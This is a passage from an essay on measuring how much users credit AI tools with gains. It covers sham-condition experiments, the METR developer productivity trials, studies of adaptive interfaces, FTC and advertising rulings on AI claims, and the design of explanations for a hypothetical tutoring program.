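A sham should look and feel like the working system, with the same delays, animations and messages, but do nothing useful. This can be hard to achieve. For example, the sham slider in the early study of social media feeds brought up new posts, which people may have liked for their own sake.

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which condition they are in. It should extend to experimenters, who may sound more enthusiastic about a system they think works. Von Felten and colleagues had a supervisor read each description of the mouse aloud, so the supervisor knew the condition. A computer could have assigned the condition and displayed the text without anyone in the room knowing which condition it was. Experimenters should also ask participants who were told nothing about a helper whether they noticed anything that made the task easier, because if many did, the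 group was not really uninformed.

Having each person try every condition keeps differences in skill between people from affecting the comparison, but experience of one condition can influence the next. Von Felten and colleagues left out a mouse with real AI support partly for this reason. Someone who has just used a mouse that steadies the cursor may find the sham disappointing, or may keep believing in the sham because the previous mouse worked. Testing each condition on a separate group avoids this but requires many more people.

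Some systems have no convincing sham version. Users would notice, for example, if a chatbot didn't answer. Researchers can still describe the same chatbot in different ways, or keep its help and remove only the part that adapts to the user. Removing the adaptation tests its value, but not the value of the help itself.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers measure the actual gain by a result that users' opinions can't change, such as the number of puzzles solved or the time taken to reach a target. Von Felten and colleagues chose a standard pointing task partly because they suspected that improvised tasks, such as word puzzles, had contributed to the mixed results of earlier studies. But researchers can still choose the wrong objective measure. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI tools write much more code without a matching increase in the new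 software they release. An experimenter who counted lines of code would therefore find a larger gain than one who counted finished programs.

Researchers should ask participants about their expectations before use, in the same units as the result. For example, they can ask, "How many of the forty will you solve with the helper, and how many would you solve without it?" The difference between the two answers is the expected gain, which researchers can compare with the credited and actual gains. A scale from "worse" to "better" doesn't allow that comparison. Because asking about expectations may strengthen them, researchers can ask only a random half of each group and check whether the two halves answer differently after use.

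After people use the system, it helps to tell them their score before asking what they would have scored without it. People who took the logic test with ChatGPT misjudged both scores, and telling them their actual score would have left only the error in their estimate of the unaided score.

Questions about working without an AI system are hard to answer consistently. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected the value of their work (METR, 2026). It asked how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers implied that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. The answers about months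 and fractions should have implied the same multiplier, but they differed noticeably.

When METR asked about speed instead of value, the median rose to 3. Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Using AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day by hand is a large speed-up, but the chart may be worth little. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Most people contacted by email didn't reply, so the figures may not represent technical workers in general. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, citing its sample size and the framing of its questions.

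Researchers can't check one user's estimate of how much a system helped, because they can't observe how that user would have done without it. They can compare only average credited and actual gains, unless they switch the system on and off at random many times for each user. Averages can hide individual errors, since the average would look accurate if half the users credited the system with six puzzles too many and half with six too few.

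### Checking transparency and understanding

A study that varies how transparent a system is should check that users noticed. The existing scales for perceived transparency and predictability are short enough to add to most experiments. Researchers can test how accurate users' mental models are by describing a few situations and asking what the system will do next. They can then compare users' accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

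With sham support, these predictions need two scores. Comparing them with the description users were given shows whether users understood it, and comparing them with the system's behaviour shows how well their mental model fits the system. Suppose users have read that mistakes lead to easier words. Someone who predicts an easier word after every mistake has understood the description perfectly, but may predict the system's behaviour no better than chance.

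The order of the questions matters too. Asking people how a system works can make them look at it more critically, as it may have done in the handwriting experiments, so it seems sensible to ask for ratings first. But people who have just rated a system highly may claim to understand it. Randomizing the order would show how much it matters.

Dropping participants who didn't believe or understand the description undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who recognise that a description of an AI is false may also be better at the task. It is safer to analyse everyone first and then separately report results for those who believed the description.

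### Deceiving participants

A sham condition usually requires researchers to deceive participants. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows this only if the study's likely value justifies it and no method without deception is feasible. The code also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data.

Small details added for realism can raise problems. To make their fake biosensor more believable, von Felten and colleagues asked people to confirm that they had no cardiovascular conditions, and excluded one person as a result. They explained the deception at the end, but participants had already answered a health question whose only purpose was to support it.

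Experimenters can avoid lying by telling everyone, as most drug trials do, that the helper will be on for some people and off for others, and that they will learn at the end which they had. This warning weakens the belief under study, since participants know their helper may be off, but it still allows a fair estimate of the actual gain. Members of the group that gets help without knowing it can likewise agree in advance to a study that doesn't describe every feature of the program until afterwards.

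Even when participants consent, the risk of harm limits how researchers can use sham AI systems. Someone who relies on a sham puzzle helper may fail to solve a few puzzles, but a specialist who relies on a sham assistant to read sleep recordings could misdiagnose a patient, so researchers should test that assistant only on old recordings.

### Help at the right and wrong moments

Researchers can also vary how well a system adapts while telling everyone the same thing. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system that offered help on general knowledge questions. Electrodes on two fingers tracked changes in skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and software tracked hesitant mouse movements. When the estimated mental load passed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. People who accepted could select any part of the question, and a language model would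 explain it.

In the aligned condition, the threshold adjusted to each person. If someone got a question wrong without an offer of help, the threshold fell by four points so that the next offer would come sooner. If someone refused help and answered correctly, it rose by four points. The misaligned condition reversed these rules, and the random condition moved the threshold up or down at random. All 32 participants used all three versions in random order, answering twenty questions with each. They knew that an AI might offer help, but not how it decided when to offer it or that there were different versions.

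| | Calibration | Misaligned | Random | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 41% | 51% | 55% | 62% |
| Offers of help, out of 20 questions | | 11.5 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| Offers accepted | | 6.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Rating of own performance | | 2.75 | 2.78 | 3.38 |

The fairest estimate of the gain from adaptation is the gap between aligned and random support, which is about 7 points (p = .008), or between one and two questions out of twenty. Liu and colleagues emphasise the larger rise from 41% to 62%. But the calibration block always came first, before the system began adapting its offers, so that 21-point rise also reflects the value of the explanations, any effect of expecting help, and growing familiarity with the task.

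Participants rated their own performance lower with misaligned and random support than with aligned support (p < .001 for both). They also found the aligned version more supportive and closer to their expectations. Nobody had told them which version they were using, so a flattering description can't explain the difference. Users can therefore sometimes tell useful adaptation from useless adaptation without an explanation of how it works.

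Participants may have noticed fairly crude differences, such as how much help they got. Under the reversed rules, someone who kept getting questions wrong without help became less and less likely to receive any. The number of offers in that condition varied widely, with a median of 16 and a standard deviation of nearly 8, which suggests that some people got an offer on almost every question and others got hardly any. Participants also accepted about three more explanations with aligned support than with random support, so they may have preferred aligned support for the amount of help as well as the timing.

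The ratings don't measure how much credit people gave the system. To measure that, the researchers would have had to ask people how many answers they thought they would have got right without help.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Some of the best evidence that credited and actual gains can have opposite signs comes from experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most of those who used AI worked with the code editor Cursor and Claude models from early 2025.

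The researchers measured the effect as

S = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

so a negative S is a saving. The developers forecast an S of −24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer when they could use AI.

A task might take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% thinks the task would have taken 119 / 0.8, or about 149 minutes, without it. The developer credits AI with saving about 30 minutes when it added 19, an error of about 49 minutes.

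These developers generally had a good idea of which tasks would take longer. Becker and colleagues report a correlation of about .6 between their forecasts for individual tasks and the actual times. The developers also recorded their own times for about fifteen tasks each, some with AI and some without, but the tasks differed so much in difficulty that a developer could have learned little from comparing the times by eye.

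Screen recordings suggest one possible reason for the mistake. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. People who judge time partly by effort could easily underestimate how long easier work took. However, the researchers considered the evidence unclear on whether developers traded speed for ease.

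The use of self-reported times probably doesn't explain the slowdown, because developers who thought AI was saving them time would be more likely to report AI tasks as too short than too long. A bigger limitation is that everyone knew when they were using AI, so the 19% combines the effect of the AI's function with the effect of developers' beliefs about it. The researchers list overoptimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown. Developers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed, and a more sceptical group might have done so on the tasks where it slowed them down. Belief may therefore have made results worse here, unlike in the invented example above.

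The trial was also small, and its setting was unusual. The participants had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. The researchers warned at the time that AI might well speed up people working on new or unfamiliar code.

### What happened when METR tried again

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why the trial didn't produce a clear answer in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

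METR (2026) calls these results an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

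Holding back tasks can hide a large gain. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect. Strong belief in a system can therefore make its actual gain harder to measure, because the people who believe in it most won't give it up for the comparison.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much. The slowdown in the first trial therefore shouldn't be taken to describe current tools. The gap between believed and measured gains may have changed too. As of its May 2026 survey report, METR knew of no other study that had compared self-reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure.

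One way to avoid the refusals is to let everyone use AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave all of them the same program to speed up. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can't show how either model compares with no AI. But researchers could ask participants who have used both models how long the same result would have taken them with the other model, and compare the speed-up implied by their answers with the measured 1.8.

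## Designing explanations for adaptive systems

A hypothetical tutoring program for fractions makes exercises one level easier after two wrong answers in a row and one level harder after three right answers in a row. Each topic ends with a ten-question quiz of fixed difficulty, so easier exercises can't raise the score by themselves. The adjustment adds half a point to the average quiz score, and the designer has to decide what to tell pupils about it.

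### Acceptance, results and accurate credit

The designer might want pupils to accept the program, learn more from it, or credit it with about half a point, and these aims can conflict.

People can accept a system without any measured gain. *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* (Ticong, 2025) describes a trial of Microsoft's office assistant at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Staff were largely satisfied, but the trial found no evidence that they had become more productive. This doesn't prove the assistant was useless, but a designer who looked only at satisfaction would have seen no reason to measure productivity.

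Better results usually matter more to the pupil, and they may not depend on an explanation, because the pupil gets the easier exercise with or without a message. An explanation could even do harm, because a pupil who learns that the program made the last few exercises easier might take less pride in solving them and practise less.

Accurate credit matters when someone has to decide whether to keep a system. Let G be the actual gain, C the credited gain and k the smallest gain that would justify using the system, all in quiz points. A user who keeps the system whenever C is larger than k makes a mistake only if k lies between G and C, and the resulting loss is |G − k|. Suppose a family wants at least one extra point in return for the subscription. If they credit the program with two points when it adds half a point, they will keep paying for something that isn't worth the price. If the program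 were nearly free, with k at 0.2, they would be right to keep it despite the same overestimate, but giving it no credit would lead them to drop a program worth keeping.

### The case for raising expectations on purpose

Kosch and colleagues suggest that describing a system's abilities, "even if highly inaccurate, can potentially increase usability," and call for more research on the idea. They think too much trust may be harmless or even desirable in a video game, but dangerous in a partly self-driving car.

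The idea is most attractive when the only goal is a better experience. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Costa and colleagues in which false feedback about bodily signals, such as heart rate, reduced people's anxiety. A pupil who is afraid of fractions might start an exercise only because she believes an AI will keep it manageable. If she then practises more, the belief will have improved her results.

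However, raised expectations don't reliably improve ratings, as the experiment with the "AI" mouse showed, and they can lower them. In an experiment by Michalco and colleagues, also cited by Kosch and colleagues, hearing that others had liked a game raised people's ratings if the game lived up to the praise and lowered them if it didn't.

Von Felten and colleagues also argue that people can't meaningfully consent to using a tool when its makers have misrepresented what it does. They consider this especially serious in workplaces and public services, where an institution buys the tool and users may be unable to refuse it. Pupils are in the same position. Von Felten and colleagues also suspect that misleading labels have more effect on people who know little about AI, though they didn't test this.

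Placebo design seems defensible in games, where k is close to zero and players enjoy illusions and lose nothing by believing that the AI is clever. That defense is poor for a tutor that a school pays for and a pupil relies on to find gaps in her knowledge. Kosch and colleagues warn that high expectations, combined with people's habit of deferring to automated systems, could shift accountability from the user to the system. And if a false description keeps ratings high, developers can't tell from the ratings that the adjustment has stopped working.

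If a system works, its designers can also raise expectations by describing it accurately. "This adds about half a point" is less exciting than "powered by AI", but users' experience is less likely to contradict it. Compared with an accurate description, a false one adds only expectations that the system can't meet.

### What regulators require of AI claims

In the United States, companies need evidence for their claims about AI products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the tool was over 98% accurate, and the FTC alleged that this was false, misleading or unsupported when made. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about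 how well such tools work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

Enforcement has continued under a new administration. Fleischaker (2026), in *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, and notes that claims to business customers need the same support as claims to consumers. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reports that the agency resolved a case against Growth Cave in January 2026. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an “AI-powered” marketing service.

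In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own review body, examined Microsoft's claim that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after successively longer periods of use. The claim was based on a survey of 885 users. Microsoft argued that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. The reviewers replied that users know Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may bias their answers. They found that the survey showed perceived productivity and didn't support an objective claim, even though Microsoft's wording included "say". They recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

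The ruling isn't legally binding, but Microsoft agreed to follow it. The rise from 67% to 75% could also have happened because people who got little from Copilot stopped using it before ten weeks. The reviewers treated Microsoft's support pages as advertising because the pages were part of a website that sold the product. A company that explains its tutor on such a page should expect reviewers to ask for evidence for its claims there too.

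The EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for AI systems, but von Felten and colleagues argue that labels influence people earlier, through marketing and product descriptions. They suggest that consumer bodies or public buyers could require independent benchmarks for AI claims. General EU consumer law already prohibits misleading claims about what a product does. The AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would therefore cover a school tutor that used a webcam to adjust exercises to a pupil's frustration, even if the pupil received a clear explanation of the adjustments.

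These rules restrict what companies claim. They do much less about users who hear an accurate description and still overestimate the benefit.

### Predictability or accuracy

Designers often have to choose between a simple rule that users can follow and a complicated one that works better. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) compared the value of each. They asked 23 people to find and click buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar held copies of eight buttons, which changed as people worked and included the one they needed either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable version, the toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons. In the other version, its contents changed at random, though the researchers arranged the sequence in advance to reach the intended accuracy.

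Everyone used all four combinations. The table shows averages, with ratings from 1 to 7.

| | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Recently used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task (seconds) | 197 | 177 | 186 | 188 |
| "I knew when the extra toolbar would have what I needed" | 2.60 | 3.44 | 2.30 | 3.74 |
| Felt in control | 3.80 | 4.66 | 3.73 | 4.73 |
| Felt that the toolbar improved their efficiency | 2.89 | 4.27 | 3.27 | 3.89 |

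The last row shows how much credit people gave each toolbar. They gave clearly more to the more accurate one, which did save them time. Predictability made them feel more in control but didn't make them faster, and its smaller effect on credit wasn't significant. The random toolbar with 70% accuracy got more credit than the predictable one with 50% (3.95 against 3.18).

This counts against the idea that people need to understand a system before they credit it with a gain. But the toolbar's usefulness was unusually easy to see, since the button was either there or not. People's average estimates of its accuracy, 50% and 69%, were almost exactly right. A pupil can't see as directly whether an easier exercise helped her learn. The experiment also doesn't show whether people gave the toolbar too much credit overall, because everyone had an adaptive toolbar throughout the main task.

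I would therefore keep a good rule for choosing exercises even if a worse one were easier to explain. But predictability is also useful. Eye tracking of 16 participants suggested that people made fewer wasted glances at the toolbar when they could follow its rule (34% against 41%). Ten of the 23 also wanted the toolbar closer to the original buttons, so that they would notice when it could help. In the tutor, the level should appear beside the exercise, where the pupil is already looking.

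### Explanations that users can correct

An explanation is more useful when people can act on it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. For each word it used, the program showed two bars indicating how strongly the word pointed to each topic. People who disagreed could drag a bar up or down.

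The program estimated how likely a word was to appear in a folder as

(p + F) / (sum of p for all words + sum of F for all words)

where F is the number of times the word appeared in that folder's example messages and p is an extra count, normally 1, that stops unseen words from getting a probability of zero. Dragging a bar upwards raised p, as if the word had appeared more often. For instance, suppose that "goalie" appears twice among 100 word occurrences in the hockey examples, and the program knows 50 words. Its probability is 3/150, or 2%. Raising its p from 1 to 7 makes that 9/156, or almost 6%. As more examples arrived, F would grow and the correction would fade, so the program raised p in proportion. Kulesza and colleagues wanted users' corrections to last because people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to ignore it.

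Forty people used the version with explanations, while 37 others could train the classifier only by putting messages in the right folder. After half an hour, the classifiers trained with explanations had an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77 for the others. People with explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. Part of that advantage may have come from a chart of important words that only they could consult during the test.

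The result reversed when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages. The people without explanations now did better (0.94 against 0.87), because they had labelled an average of 182 messages, compared with 47 for the others. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the word controls drew people away from labelling. People with the controls still rated their version as more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6). Users can therefore like a control that distracts them from something that would have helped more.

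A tutor could offer a "stay at this level" button, with a way to undo it. The designer would have to check that pupils didn't use the button to avoid hard exercises.

### Starting simple

Springer and Whittaker propose giving a short explanation first and more only when the user asks, an approach designers call progressive disclosure. Early word processors used it to hide advanced controls from beginners. For the mood meter, Springer and Whittaker imagine a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The first press would show a sentence about word weights, the second a few influential words, and later presses the remaining words and details of how the researchers built the model. One student they interviewed had already tried to press the existing button a second time and was disappointed that it had nothing more to show.

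They inferred this rule from their two studies and didn't test it. The experiment on training-data explanations offers some support, since people got through more detail when it came in steps. But progressive disclosure has a weakness when the aim is for users to credit the system accurately, because they ask for explanations mainly when something surprises them. A pupil who wrongly believes that the program is helping, and sees nothing odd, won't ask for one. The size of the benefit should therefore appear without her having to ask, while the details of the program's rule can wait until she does.

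A designer can also check for surprise directly. The tutor could ask pupils to guess their quiz score before revealing it, then show a fuller explanation if the guess is off by more than two points.

| Choice | In the tutor | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the system senses, what it changes and when | "Your level goes down after two wrong answers in a row" | Gajos and colleagues found that a predictable rule increased people's sense of control. More accurate credit is an inference. |
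| Make changes visible and checkable | A level number beside each exercise | An inference, partly from what users of the toolbar asked for |
| Let users correct the system | A "stay at this level" button with an undo | Kulesza and colleagues tested correction and explanation together, on sorting messages |
| Match detail to surprise | More detail after an unexpected score | The dating-site experiment tested this for trust. Its effect on credit is an inference. |
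| Start simple and offer more | A "Why?" button | An inference by Springer and Whittaker, with some support for giving detail in steps |
| Report the benefit against a baseline, with its uncertainty | Quiz averages with and without adjustment | An inference |

### Three messages about one adjustment

To report a baseline, the tutor needs one. It could choose half of a pupil's topics at random and give the exercises for those topics in a fixed order. Suppose that a pupil has finished six topics of each kind and then gets two exercises wrong. The tutor could show her any of these messages:

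- Persuasion only: "Our AI has personalised your next exercise to help you learn faster."
- Mechanism: "Your level has gone from 4 to 3. It goes down after two wrong answers in a row and up after three right ones."
- Mechanism and results: the same message, followed by "You have averaged 7.2 out of 10 on topics with adjustment and 6.5 without. That gap could be luck. Across 400 pupils, adjustment added about half a point."

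The warning about luck is necessary. If a pupil's quiz scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, her results from six topics of each kind are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.6. She would need about 70 topics of each kind to estimate her own gain to within half a point, and she is unlikely to study that many. An average over hundreds of pupils is much more precise, but she may benefit more or less than the average pupil.

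My predictions for the three messages are as follows:

| | Mental model | Rating of own performance | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | Too vague to predict anything | May rise at first, then fall if the pupil keeps failing | Rises whether or not the adjustment helps |
| Mechanism | The pupil can predict the next change of level | Could fall, because the message draws attention to mistakes | The pupil notices the adjustment but has to guess what it is worth |
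| Mechanism and results | The pupil can also compare results with a baseline | Changes little beyond the effect of the mechanism message | Moves towards half a point, from above or below |

To test them, a designer could recruit adults taking a refresher course in mathematics and tell them that the program may not always work as described. Each person would get one of the three messages, with either the working adjustment or a sham. In the sham groups, each person would receive the sequence of difficulty levels the program had chosen for someone else. The exercises would be as hard on average as in the working groups, but their difficulty would not depend on the person's own answers.

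People who know the rule should sometimes see the sham lower their level after a right answer, and so give it less credit. People who see only the persuasive message have no rule to check it against, so they should credit the sham almost as much as the working program. The results in the third message would have to be real in every group, so the 400-pupil average shown to people using the sham would have to come from earlier users of the sham.

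The designer would ask people about their expectations before the course, and afterwards about their understanding, their performance and how much they credit the system. People who had seen their results could repeat the numbers, so the designer should also ask about a new topic a month later. A real choice, such as whether to give up part of their payment to keep the adjustment on, would be even better evidence.

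If people's estimates of the gain vary with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a half-point difference between two messages would take about 250 people per group, or 1,500 in all. The designer should also record practice time and quiz scores. If the honest figure of half a point in the third message discourages people and they practise less, they could end up crediting the system more accurately but getting worse results.
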